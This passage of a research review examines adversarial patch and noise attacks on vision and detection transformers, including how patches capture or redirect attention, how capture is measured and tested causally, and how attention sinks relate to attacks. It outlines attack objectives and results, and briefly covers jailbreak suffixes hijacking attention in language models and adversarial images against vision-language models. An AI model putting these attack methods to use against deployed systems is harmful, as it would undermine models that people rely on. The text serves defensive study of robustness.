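The formula contains no keys. Both the sampling points and their weights depend only on the query token, so the content at a sampled point does not affect its weight. An attacker who alters one token can change the values other tokens sample there, but cannot make it match their queries. The attacker therefore cannot exploit the mean query, which makes capture possible in ordinary attention. A distant token takes in the patch only if one of its sampling points lands there, and the attacker can move those points only by changing the distant token's own features.

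### Steering the sampling points

Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, divide this task between two patches. A source patch steers the sampling points of other tokens towards a chosen location, and a target patch at that location supplies the harmful content. Their 2023 preprint, *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, describes the method in detail. The main loss for the source patch is the average squared distance between the sampling points and the target location t:

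L_in = mean of ‖p + Δpₖ − t‖²

The attacker minimises the average, which is taken over all queries, heads, layers and points. The attacker also optimises the target patch to maximise the detector's ordinary training loss. Both steps require the model's weights.

A second term for the source patch is meant to raise the attention weights at the redirected points. As written in the preprint, this term rewards a higher average pre-softmax score across all the points. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores leaves its weights unchanged, so the term can increase without giving any point more attention. The distance term probably accounts for most of the redirection.

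Alam and colleagues also tried three attacks without a separate target patch. The first only pulls the sampling points towards a location, the second only pushes them away from it, and the third uses a single patch that both attracts the points and carries the harmful content. They optimised the patches on 360 COCO images and tested them on 40 others. The patches were 12 to 48 pixels wide in 768×768 images, so the largest covered 0.4% of the image.

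The two-patch attack reduced Deformable DETR's average precision to 0%. The single combined patch did too, so the second patch is convenient for the attacker but not necessary. Attacks that only moved the sampling points needed larger patches to do serious damage. An adaptation of Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool had little effect even at the largest patch size, which supports the argument that attacks on shared keys do not carry over to deformable attention.

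It is less clear how the source patch influences distant tokens. Its pixels can affect them through the backbone, whose features draw on wide areas of the image, or through tokens that already sample near the patch and pass its content on in the next layer. Alam and colleagues do not separate these routes. Their other tests suggest that each patch has limited reach, because adding source patches strengthened the attack and spreading them evenly over the image worked better than placing them at random. *Corrupting Attention*, by Jayasundara and colleagues, also describes the source patch as redirecting nearby tokens.

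The attack also worked on MVDeTr, which combines seven camera views to locate pedestrians. Patches covering 0.1% of the total view area reduced its detection accuracy to 0%. At the patch sizes used, this means patches in about three of the seven views. Tokens from one view have sampling points in all the others, so an attacker visible to a few cameras can disrupt the combined result. Alam and colleagues suggest printing the source patch on a T-shirt and the target patch on a bag, but their experiments were digital.

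### Patches placed on the object

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool for a different reason in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*. They argue that object and background tokens have such different features that one patch cannot easily attract attention from both. Their Localized Query Attack (LQA) puts the patch on the object and is meant to strengthen attention only between the patch and other tokens in the same box. LQA raised attention on object tokens by 4.8 times as much as on background tokens, compared with 1.3 times for Patch-Fool.

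LQA also attacks the decoder. Each object query combines information from the encoder with its own earlier state, which is carried forward by a residual connection. The attacker cannot alter the learned object queries, but one of LQA's loss terms reduces the residual's share of this combination, so the encoder's corrupted output has more influence. Two other loss terms push predictions towards "no object" and keep the patch smooth.

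Wang and colleagues optimised their patches on DETR and tested them on five other detectors, which is in effect a black-box attack. They scaled each patch to 0.13 times the height of the person's box and placed it in the middle of the box. The table gives the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on INRIA Person, a set of pedestrian photographs. The plain patch was optimised with a loss on the detector's output and no attention term.

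| Detector | No attack | Plain patch | Patch-Fool | LQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-DETR | 80.9 | 48.1 | 47.1 | 16.5 |
| DAB-DETR | 79.8 | 53.5 | 45.9 | 19.4 |
| Conditional-DETR | 75.0 | 36.8 | 18.7 | 6.5 |
| Deformable-DETR | 81.2 | 44.7 | 38.7 | 24.6 |
| DINO | 85.0 | 68.3 | 72.5 | 46.5 |

DINO here is a detector with deformable attention, unrelated to the self-supervised model of the same name. Its Swin transformer backbone may partly explain its resistance. The other four detectors use ResNet-50, as DETR commonly does, so part of the transfer may come from similar backbones instead of similar attention.

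On photographs of people from COCO, LQA lowered mAP by 39.2 points on average, and the next best attack lowered it by 28.9. Wang and colleagues report 33.8 for LQA, which does not match their five individual results. All the attacks used patches of the same size, so the differences between them do not come from how much of the person the patch hides.

In an ablation, balancing the losses appeared to matter as much as choosing them. The plain patch lowers mAP on INRIA by 30.1 points on average. Adding the decoder term increases the drop to 34.4 points, adding the encoder term increases it to about 51, and the full method reaches 57.7. But when Wang and colleagues gave the encoder, decoder and output terms equal, fixed weights instead of adjusting the weights during training, the drop was only 38.4 points, slightly less than the best rival attack achieved. Patch-Fool had shown the same sensitivity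 to loss balancing on classifiers.

A patch on the object does not have to affect distant tokens, which explains why even the plain patch works on Deformable-DETR. Its success there is therefore compatible with the failure of attacks that rely on shared keys. Wang and colleagues also displayed the patch on a tablet and filmed it with a phone. They show selected frames in which two detectors miss people, but give no success rate, and report that lighting and viewing angle strongly affected the outcome.

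### Faint noise over the whole image

Two recent attacks use no patch and instead change every pixel slightly, by at most 8/255, over ten optimisation steps. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, the Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient (AFOG). The name is misleading here because its "attention" is a map of pixel weights that belongs to the attack, not the transformer's own attention. AFOG multiplies the noise by this map and updates both to make the detector's boxes and labels wrong. The map improves results by 15.1% on average over the same attack without it. A variant, AFOG-V, tries to make all detections vanish.

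Yahn and colleagues found that DETR's attention maps changed along with its predictions. A token on an elephant attended to the rest of the animal at first but no longer did by the eighth step. When AFOG failed to remove an object, the corresponding structure in the attention map usually survived. Changing the attention maps was not AFOG's objective, and the correlation does not show which change caused the other. AFOG's faint noise also worked against a convolutional detector, reducing SSD-300 from 76.1 to 0.5 mAP.

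Jayasundara and colleagues made the encoder's attention the target and left the detector's output out of the loss. They select the tokens inside confidently detected boxes, compute a corrupted version of each token's attention logits from the clean image, and optimise the noise to bring the actual logits close to it. Besides dispersion (equal logits) and re-ranking (reversed order), they tried permutation, which shuffles the logits among the keys, and peak-suppression, which gives the highest logit to the key that had the lowest and sets all the others to the minimum. The scores are mAP on COCO for DETR-R50 and for DINO with a large Swin backbone:

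| Detector | No attack | Random noise of the same strength | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Permutation | Peak-suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| DINO-Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 9.22 | 1.59 |

Dispersion and capture have opposite effects on the attention weights but similar effects on the output. Queries that spread their attention evenly all receive the same average of the values, while captured queries all receive the patch's value. In both cases, tokens on different objects lose the context that was specific to them.

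The attack worked best on the final encoder layer. Targeting that layer alone left DETR-R50 with 0.97 mAP, compared with 3.60 for the first layer, 7.36 for the third and 1.03 for all six together. Jayasundara and colleagues attribute this to the final layer feeding the decoder directly.

They conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself because four different corruptions all ruin detection. Random noise is too weak a control to support that conclusion. The optimised noise passes through the backbone before it reaches the encoder, so it may damage the features, and therefore the values, as well as the attention weights. A better control would use noise of the same strength, optimised to disrupt the backbone's features without regard to attention.

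DINO uses deformable attention, where the corruption targets cover only the weights of the few sampled points, not their positions. Evening out the weights of points that still lie on the right object should not be enough to cut DINO's mAP from 56.8 to 4.7, so the noise probably does other damage too.

Nor is direct corruption of attention always the strongest attack. Jayasundara and colleagues compare their method with AFOG but not with AFOG-V, which Yahn and colleagues ran with the same noise limit and number of steps:

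| Detector | Encoder attention | No attack | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | Global | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | Global | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO-R50 | Deformable | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO-ConvNeXt | Deformable | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO-Swin-L | Deformable | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO-EVA | Deformable | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

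Dispersion is clearly stronger on the two models with global attention, while AFOG-V is stronger on all four with deformable attention. Re-ranking, however, beats AFOG-V on DINO-Swin-L (1.44 against 2.4). Sparse attention offers no visible protection against faint noise.

Noise made for one detector also harms others of the same family. Dispersion noise optimised on DETR-R50 left DINO-R50 with 12.2 mAP, and noise optimised on DINO-R50 left DETR-R50 with 12.4. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) likewise found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* that attacks transferred well between detection transformers but much less well to other types of network.

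In Jayasundara and colleagues' main comparison, DETR-R50 scores 21.0 mAP under Attention-Fool and 0.97 under their own attack. The comparison takes its earlier results from Yahn and colleagues. The two scores reflect different threat models. Attention-Fool could change pixels by any amount, but only in less than 0.64% of the image, and it had to disrupt the detection of objects outside that area. Noise attacks such as theirs change every pixel, including those on the objects, by an amount that is hard to see. An attacker could in principle print a patch and leave it in the scene, but adding this kind of noise requires access to the digital image before it reaches the detector.

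The test conditions also differ. The 21.0 comes from 100 images on which the unattacked model scored 53.0, and the 0.97 from 5,000 images on which it scored 42.1. The comparison lists 10–150 steps for Attention-Fool, although Lovisotto and colleagues used 1,000 against DETR. It also uses their result for the DETR version on which their combined attack was weakest. On DETR-R101, the same small patch reduced mAP to 2.07.

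## Measuring capture, and testing whether it causes the error

To check whether a patch has captured attention, a researcher has to decide which attention weights to count and how to combine them across queries, heads and layers. Different choices can give very different figures for the same patch. No measurement of attention can show by itself whether capture causes the model's error.

### Measures within one head

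Because the key share is an average over queries, a share of 50% can mean that every query gives the key half its attention, or that half the queries give it all of theirs. Counting the queries whose attention to the key exceeds a threshold, as Lovisotto and colleagues did for their artificial head, separates these cases. But with their threshold of 0.99, a query that gives the key 0.98 of its attention is not counted.

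Row entropy describes how widely one query spreads its attention:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

The entropy of a query's attention is 0 when the query attends to a single key, and ln n, or 5.3 for 197 tokens, when it attends to all keys equally. The table gives the three measures for invented attention patterns in a head with 197 tokens. In every row except the last, any attention that does not go to the patch is spread evenly over the other keys.

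| Pattern | Key share of the patch | Queries giving the patch over 90% | Mean row entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query attends equally to all keys | 0.5% | 0% | 5.3 |
| Every query gives the patch half its attention | 50% | 0% | 3.3 |
| Half the queries give the patch everything, the rest nothing | 50% | 50% | 2.6 |
| Every query gives the patch everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Every query attends only to its own token | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |

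Entropy is 0 both under complete capture and when every token attends only to itself, so it can show that attention is concentrated but not where. *PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, uses a related quantity, the number of other tokens that each token attends to. It sorted images from BraTS, a collection of brain scans, into five groups by the average of this number in the last layer of a ViT. Groups with more widely spread attention were less vulnerable to attack. The groups may also have differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

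All these measures weight the queries equally, but a ViT classifier reads only the class token. In the last layer, a patch could capture the other 196 queries without affecting the classifier's output. It could also change the label by capturing only the class token's query, which would raise the patch's key share by just half a percentage point.

### Averages over heads and layers

The score by which Fu and colleagues position their patch is the column sum of token p, added up over the heads h of one layer:

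sₚ = Σₕ Σᵢ aᵢₚ

This is the sum of the token's key shares over the heads, multiplied by the number of queries. Like an average over heads, it does not distinguish one fully captured head from a slight increase in all of them. Suppose that a layer has 12 heads and 197 tokens. In one case, the patch takes all the attention in one head and an even share in the others. In the other case, it takes the same modest share in every head:

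| | Share in head 1 | Share in each of heads 2–12 | Average share | Patch-Fool's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One captured head | 100% | 0.5% | 8.8% | 208 |
| No captured head | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 208 |

If the average covers all 144 heads of ViT-Base, one captured head gives the patch an average attention share of 1.2%, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary token's 0.5%. The 28–33% in *DRIFT* is also an average over layers and heads, so it could come from nearly complete capture in a third of the heads or from a moderate pull in all of them. It would be more informative to report the number of heads in which the patch's share exceeds some threshold, or the highest share in each layer. Either figure also needs a baseline from the clean image, since some squares attract attention without an attacker.

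Attention rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema published in 2020, tries to follow content from the input squares to the final tokens. The usual version averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix A, mixes it equally with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across the L layers:

R = ½(A_L + I) · … · ½(A₂ + I) · ½(A₁ + I)

The row of R for the class token estimates how much each square contributed to it. The estimate depends heavily on which layer the capture happens in. Suppose a 12-layer model has even attention in every layer but one, where every query in every head gives the patch all its attention. If that is layer 1, rollout credits the patch with about 50% of every token's final state. The figure roughly halves with each later layer, and if it is layer 12, the patch gets 0.5%, the same as any other square. By then, rollout treats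 the patch's token as an even mixture of the whole image, so it spreads the credit for attention to that token evenly across all the squares.

Rollout also leaves out the values and the feed-forward networks, and its equal weighting of the residual connection is a guess. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) compared DeiT-S's rollout maps for original images with its maps for faintly changed images. The average correlation between them was 0.87 to 0.92 for three types of attack. This shows no large overall shift in attention, but a few heads could have changed a lot without much effect on the averaged maps.

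### Gradients and values

Gu and colleagues wanted a measure that also works for convolutional networks, which have no attention weights. They computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel, added up its absolute values inside the patch and divided by the total for the image. With a 16-pixel patch and the true class's score, the patch held 1.98% of the total on DeiT-small and 0.42% on ResNet50. The patch covers 0.51% of the image, so its share of the gradient was about four times its share of the area on DeiT-small and slightly less than its share of the area on ResNet50. The largest gradient in the image fell inside the patch 8.3% of the time on DeiT-small and 0.17% of the time on ResNet50.

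These figures show that the label depends on the patch more in DeiT than in ResNet, but they are not attention weights. The gradient measures how the score would respond to a further small change in the pixels, through the values as well as the attention weights. Gu and colleagues write that under attack, the patch's attention weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. If this were true in every head, the label would depend almost entirely on the patch. But 98% of the gradient lies outside the patch, so capture was probably partial or limited to some heads.

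A large attention weight matters little if the value it multiplies is small. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 to measure the length of the weighted value instead of the weight alone. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, build on this work to study attacks on language models. For token i, the contribution of token p through head h is

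yᵢₚ = aᵢₚ · xₚ · W

where xₚ is the vector of token p and W combines the head's value matrix with the matrix that carries its output back into the token's vector. If a patch receives 90% of the attention but its value has a length of 0.1, its contribution has a length of 0.09. The other tokens together contribute up to 0.1 if their values have a length of 1, so the captured head can still pass on more of the scene than of the patch. Conversely, a patch with 10% of the attention and a value of length 20 dominates the output without capturing the head.

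The length of a token's contribution doesn't reflect its direction, and large contributions from two heads can cancel. Ben-Tov and colleagues sum each token's contribution over heads, take its dot product with the layer's total attention output, and divide by the squared length of that output. The scores add up to 1 over all tokens. They show which tokens determine the output of one layer, but later layers may not use that output.

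### What a captured head does to the other tokens

If every query gives key p the same weight a, the head's output for token i is

oᵢ = a·vₚ + (1 − a)·uᵢ

where vₚ is the patch's value and uᵢ is the average of the other values, weighted by the rest of query i's attention. The first term is the same for every token, so the outputs for two tokens i and j differ by

oᵢ − oⱼ = (1 − a)·(uᵢ − uⱼ)

At a = 0.9, the difference between any two outputs is a tenth of what it would be if the queries attended only to the other tokens, and at a = 0.99 it is a hundredth.

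The tokens themselves need not become so similar, because of the residual connection. Even if the patch completely captures every head in a layer, the attention step adds the same vector to every token, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. The tokens miss the context that the layer would normally supply, though any heads the patch hasn't captured still supply part of it. Gu and colleagues' formula for how an attacked token spreads leaves out the residual connection, so it makes the replacement look more complete than it is.

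How alike the tokens become depends on the length of the common vector. Take two tokens of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other, and add to both a vector of length c that is perpendicular to the two. The cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to

c² / (1 + c²)

which is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.9 for c = 3 and 0.99 for c = 10. The next normalisation layer then scales the longer vectors back down, which shrinks the differences between tokens by a factor of √(1 + c²), or about 3.2 for c = 3. A patch with a short value can therefore capture a layer and do little harm, while one with a very long value can drown out the scene.

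Capture in one layer could also affect capture in the next. Before normalisation, a vector common to all tokens shifts every key equally, which does not change the attention weights, but it also shifts the mean query. If that shift favours the patch's key, the patch will capture attention more easily in the next layer.

### Evidence that capture causes the error

The best evidence comes from DETR, where patches optimised only to draw attention sharply reduced detection. Because DETR's backbone mixes neighbouring areas, each patch altered several tokens, and any of them could have done the damage. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore ran the backbone on both the clean and the patched image, and replaced the one token whose key the attack had targeted with its clean counterpart. All the other tokens kept their patched versions. These are the mAP scores for the 64-pixel patch before and after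 the replacement:

| Model | No attack | Attention loss only | With one clean token | Output loss only | With one clean token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 53.0 | 29.5 | 52.1 | 34.9 | 39.0 |
| DETR-DC5-R50 | 54.3 | 15.0 | 53.5 | 17.7 | 17.5 |
| DETR-R101 | 54.4 | 2.05 | 50.7 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| DETR-DC5-R101 | 56.7 | 10.2 | 57.1 | 34.7 | 35.7 |

Replacing one token out of at least 625 undid 93% or more of the damage from the attention loss. DETR-R101 stayed 3.7 points below its clean score with the 64-pixel patch and 0.8 points below it with a 48-pixel patch, so the claim in the results caption that the single token accounts for the entire effect is slightly too strong for that model. A larger patch presumably does more damage through the neighbouring tokens.

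The test excluded objects that the patch mostly covered, so the targeted token must have affected detection elsewhere in the image. At an ordinary attention weight of 1/625, it would have needed a value vector hundreds of times longer than usual to dominate another token's output. The token must therefore have received much more attention than usual, had an exceptionally long value vector, or both.

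Lovisotto and colleagues describe their ablation as replacing a key, but they replaced a unit of the backbone's output, from which DETR computes the query, the key and the value. The ablation therefore shows which token causes the error, but not whether it does so by attracting attention or through its content. The same test would not help with a token-aligned patch on a ViT either, because replacing the patch's only token would remove the patch.

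By contrast, replacing the same token undid at most 22% of the damage caused by patches optimised on the detector's output, and none of it on DETR-DC5-R50. A patch can evidently ruin detection without relying on that token, but it might still rely on capture, because another token under the patch could have drawn the attention instead.

Gu and colleagues found that smoothing the attention weights made DeiT harder to fool, and concluded that attention causes the vulnerability. However, smoothing weakens every strong connection, including legitimate ones, and changes the gradients that the attacker follows. The improvement is therefore consistent with their explanation but does not show that capture is the cause.

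### Evidence that capture is not the whole explanation

Lovisotto and colleagues report that patches sometimes fooled DeiT-B while barely changing the attention map in the last layer. For each image, they displayed a head with large changes, so an unlucky choice of head is unlikely to explain the result. But their attack can target any layer, and a patch that captures attention in an early layer alters the tokens before they reach the last one. A patch can therefore cause an error without capturing attention in the last layer, and a map of that layer alone is a poor test for capture.

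The attention objective without normalisation is harder to interpret. It barely reduced ViT-B's accuracy, and Patch-Fool's attention term weakened the attack when Fu and colleagues simply added it to the cross-entropy. If those patches captured attention, capture alone is not enough to cause an error. But both results measure accuracy rather than attention, so the optimisation may have failed to capture much attention.

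Errors also occur without capture. In *Corrupting Attention*, noise that spread attention evenly also destroyed DETR's detection. This suggests that disrupted attention can be harmful without one dominant key, although the noise may also have damaged the image features. The paper does not establish how the corruption reaches the detector's predictions. A single patch can also fool MLP-Mixer, which has no attention mechanism.

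The evidence that capture contributes to the error is stronger than the evidence that it is sufficient or necessary. Capture is not sufficient in general, because the algebra shows that the damage also depends on the patch's value and on what the residual connection preserves. MLP-Mixer and the even-spreading attack show that it is not necessary for adversarial errors in general either. It may still be necessary for the most effective single-token patches on particular transformers, such as ViT-B, and no result so far rules this out.

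The evidence that attention capture contributes to the error comes from comparing attacks that differ only in their objective. Adding a term that rewards attention to the patch made the momentum attack clearly stronger on ViT-B-384. The gain was much smaller on DeiT-B, which suggests that the contribution varies between models, or that ordinary attacks on DeiT-B already draw enough attention.

### An experiment that would separate weights from values

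*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention maps provide only correlational evidence, and that establishing which components drive a model's computation requires intervening on them. For a patch, the right intervention would change the attention weights without changing the pixels. A researcher would run the model on the clean image and on the patched image and save the attention weights of every head in every layer. Two further runs would then exchange the weights:

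| Image the model receives | Attention weights it uses | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Normal accuracy |
| Patched | Clean | Harm from the patch's content alone |
| Clean | Patched | Harm from the changed weights alone |
| Patched | Patched | The full attack |

In the exchanged runs, the model would compute new values in each layer but combine them using the attention weights saved from the other image. If accuracy recovers when the patched image runs with the clean image's attention weights, the change in attention is necessary for the patch to work. If accuracy collapses when the clean image runs with the patched image's attention weights, misdirected attention is harmful by itself, even when it goes to an ordinary square of the image.

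Accuracy might also stay high in both exchanged runs and fall only in the full attack. That would mean the patch's content does harm only when many tokens take in a lot of it, and that capture amplifies this harm. This outcome seems quite likely because the weight multiplies the value.

Restoring all the weights would also undo changes that have nothing to do with the patch's key. A narrower version restores only the attention to the patch. It sets the patch's weight for each query back to its clean value, a*ᵢₚ, and rescales the query's other weights so that they still sum to 1:

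aᵢⱼ ← aᵢⱼ · (1 − a*ᵢₚ) / (1 − aᵢₚ), for j ≠ p

Both versions need a control, since fixing the attention weights could impair the model even without an attack. A suitable control would replace the patch with a square of random noise and again take the weights from the clean image.

A patch may depend on capture only because the attacker's optimiser was able to use it. A stricter test of necessity would let the attacker optimise a new patch against a model whose attention weights stay fixed at their clean values. If the new patch did as much damage as the old one, capture would be just one way to cause the error. The Pay No Attention attack in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* does not test this, because it holds the weights constant only when computing the gradient, and the model still recalculates them for each altered image.

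No published study of image patches appears to have run either exchange. The closest is *Seeing No Evil* (2026), which increased a vision-language model's attention to its instructions while leaving the adversarial image unchanged. This cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 26%. In language models, Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention to an attacker's text and, separately, copied attention outputs from successful attacks into failed ones. They found that the flow of information from the attacker's text through attention was necessary and mostly sufficient for the attack.

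Masking a suspect token is easier than exchanging weights, but it can't show whether the harm came from the token's large weights or from its content, because it removes both. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) masks tokens in a robot's visual encoders by adding a negative bias to their attention logits in every layer, so that other tokens take in almost nothing from them. If the robot recovers, the masked tokens were responsible for the error.

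## Tokens that dominate without an attacker, and language models

Masking a token because it attracts most of the attention makes sense only if such dominance is abnormal, but in many transformers it occurs without any attack. Large language models routinely give most of their attention to one token, usually the first in the text, and many large vision transformers do something similar with a few squares of plain background. A token that draws a large share of attention in normal use is called an attention sink. Its key matches almost every query, as an attacker's key must, but it usually does no harm.

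### The first token in language models

A language model generates text one token at a time and stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to save memory by storing only the most recent keys and values. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to a choice among five equally likely tokens. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when it stored only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it stored the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions but hardly used their content.

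The collapse happens because softmax makes each query's attention weights sum to 1. If the first token holds 95% of a query's attention, deleting its key multiplies all the other weights by 20, and the output then comes entirely from tokens that barely matched the query.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that have a sink, meaning that the first token's key share exceeds 30%. On ordinary text, 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B had a sink, as did 77% in the older GPT2-XL. With random tokens, the figure for Llama-3-8B was still 91%. It fell to zero when the text was a single token repeated, because all the tokens then have identical vectors and share the attention.

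In Llama-3-8B, the first token's key is much shorter than the average key, but the token receives the most attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. The attacker's key did the same in the artificial head example.

### How a sink lets a head do almost nothing

Softmax makes each query's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token is relevant to the query. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models learn to put the surplus attention on a token where it does little damage. Suppose such a sink holds 95% of a query's attention and the weighted average of the other values has length 1. If the sink's value has length 0.1, the head's output has length at most 0.145, and the residual connection carries the querying token forward almost unchanged. If the sink's value has length 3, the output has length at least 2.8. The attention maps are identical, but the first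 case is a typical sink and the second is a damaging capture. An attacker therefore needs a key that attracts attention and a value that carries a harmful signal.

Measurements fit this account. Gu, Pang and colleagues found that the first token's value vector, like its key vector, is much shorter than average. When they trained language models of up to a billion parameters with a sigmoid function in place of softmax, so that a query's attention weights no longer had to sum to 1, no sinks appeared.

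Gated attention keeps softmax and gives the head another way to output nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a learned gate:

output = Y · σ(XW)

Here Y is the ordinary output of the head, X is the normalised vector of the token that issued the query, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which gives numbers between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 suppresses the head's output for that token without a sink. The first token's share of attention, averaged over layers, was 46.7% in an ordinary model and 4.8% in a gated one. In layer 21, it was 83% in the ordinary model and 4% in the gated one. Gating also improved the models, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 in one with 15 billion parameters.

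Researchers still disagree about what causes sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that they follow from a collapse in the first token's internal vector and are not an artefact of softmax. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a dominant first token in Mamba, a type of model without softmax attention, although its measure relies on a reconstructed equivalent of attention weights. By contrast, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) defends the link between softmax and sinks for tasks that depend on a trigger in the input. Sinks disappeared or shrank when the sigmoid and gating experiments changed the sum-to-one rule or its consequences, which is strong evidence that the rule contributes but does not show that it is the only cause.

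Researchers disagree about what a sink does, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Some see it as an empty position for unwanted attention, while others think the model stores information there for later use. If the second view is right, corrupting a sink's value could do real damage.

### Massive activations

Sinks often coincide with a few extremely large values in a layer's output. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B has at most four such values among the roughly 40,000 in a layer's output. The largest is about 2,000, which is 10,000 times the typical magnitude. They occur only in the first token and the first full stop or line break, always at the same two positions in the token's vector.

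Normalisation divides such a vector by its length, which the two huge numbers almost entirely determine, so the result is nearly fixed. In Llama-2-7B, the other 4,094 numbers together contribute on the order of 1% of that length, so the token's key and value hardly depend on the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the huge numbers to one or two early blocks, which greatly amplify any token whose vector points in one particular direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger down to a single number in the input to such a block.

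Setting the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy on a set of standard tests from 69.0% to 36.8%. Fixing them at their average values made no difference, so the model needs them to be large but does not use them to carry information about the text. Zeroing them also changes the token's key, so the heads presumably lose their sink and attend to other tokens instead.

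Transformers can work without massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a small language model an extra learned key and value, the model did not develop massive activations and performed just as well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that they could suppress either massive activations or sinks alone without making the model worse at predicting text.

### Background squares and registers

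In vision transformers, any square can become a sink. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model, the predecessor of DINOv3, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens stood out in the attention maps and usually came from squares that closely resembled their neighbours, such as patches of sky. Only the three largest DINOv2 models had them, but two other model families had them at the size of ViT-Base.

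The tokens with long vectors had lost much of their local content. A simple classifier could predict a token's position in the image from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of the long ones. However, a single long token was much more useful for classifying the whole image. On photographs of aircraft, a classifier identified the correct type 79.1% of the time from one long token, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative squares to store information about the whole image.

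They added registers to give the model dedicated space for this. Registers are extra learned tokens that belong to no part of the image, and the model discards them at the end. With registers, the long vectors disappeared from the image squares. DINOv2's segmentation score rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and its score on one test of finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four registers.

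Sun, Chen and colleagues doubt that registers store anything about the image. In every layer, they replaced the register vectors with averages over 10,000 training images, and the largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%. A register that is the same for every image can act only as a fixed bias. Their finding does not contradict the aircraft result, since a token may contain information that the classifier does not need.

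In the same model, one register receives most of the class token's attention in the last layer. A test for capture that looks only for a dominant key would therefore flag every clean image.

### Could a patch take over a sink?

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identified a small set of neurons that create the long vectors and, by editing their activity, made a long vector appear at any chosen position. An adversarial patch that triggered the same neurons would presumably become a sink and so attract attention.

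The existing sink would then be a rival. If it holds a share s of a query's attention, the logit of the patch's key must be higher by

ln(1 / (1 − s))

than it would need to be if the sink were absent. This is 1.6 for a share of 80% and 4.6 for 99%. With 196 ordinary rivals, the lead needed to take 90% of the attention rises from 7.5 to 9.1 or 12.1, which makes capture harder but not out of reach.

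The attacker's bigger problem is controlling the token's content. Once a token has massive activations, normalisation makes its value nearly the same for every image, so the patch cannot use that token to send a signal the attacker chooses. At most, the patch could use it to reduce the output of heads that would otherwise pass on useful context. This limit does not apply to the first attention layer of the standard DETR, because there is no normalisation before it.

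*Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It covers 25 vision-language models, in which a language model reads a written question together with tokens made from an image. In ten of the models, image tokens sometimes developed massive activations. Across nine of those ten, a sink formed in about 97% of the runs with a massive activation, almost always on the same token, and in less than 1% of the other runs. A token counted as a sink if it received at least 30% of the attention that the text gave to the image, which may be a small part of the text's total attention.

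Ngnawé and colleagues then changed images by at most 1/255 per pixel value, using the model's weights to push image tokens towards or away from the direction that triggers a massive activation. In the eight models with suitable images, they created a massive activation in 53–100% of the images that lacked one. In nine models, they removed existing massive activations in 95–100% of images. But the models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93–100% of attempts, and accuracy on open questions changed by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

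An attacker can therefore create the state that normally produces a sink. This alone rarely changes the model's answer, as expected if sinks have harmless values. But the attack did not try to change the answer, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could do both at once. It also altered the whole image, and a patch confined to one region might not have the same control.

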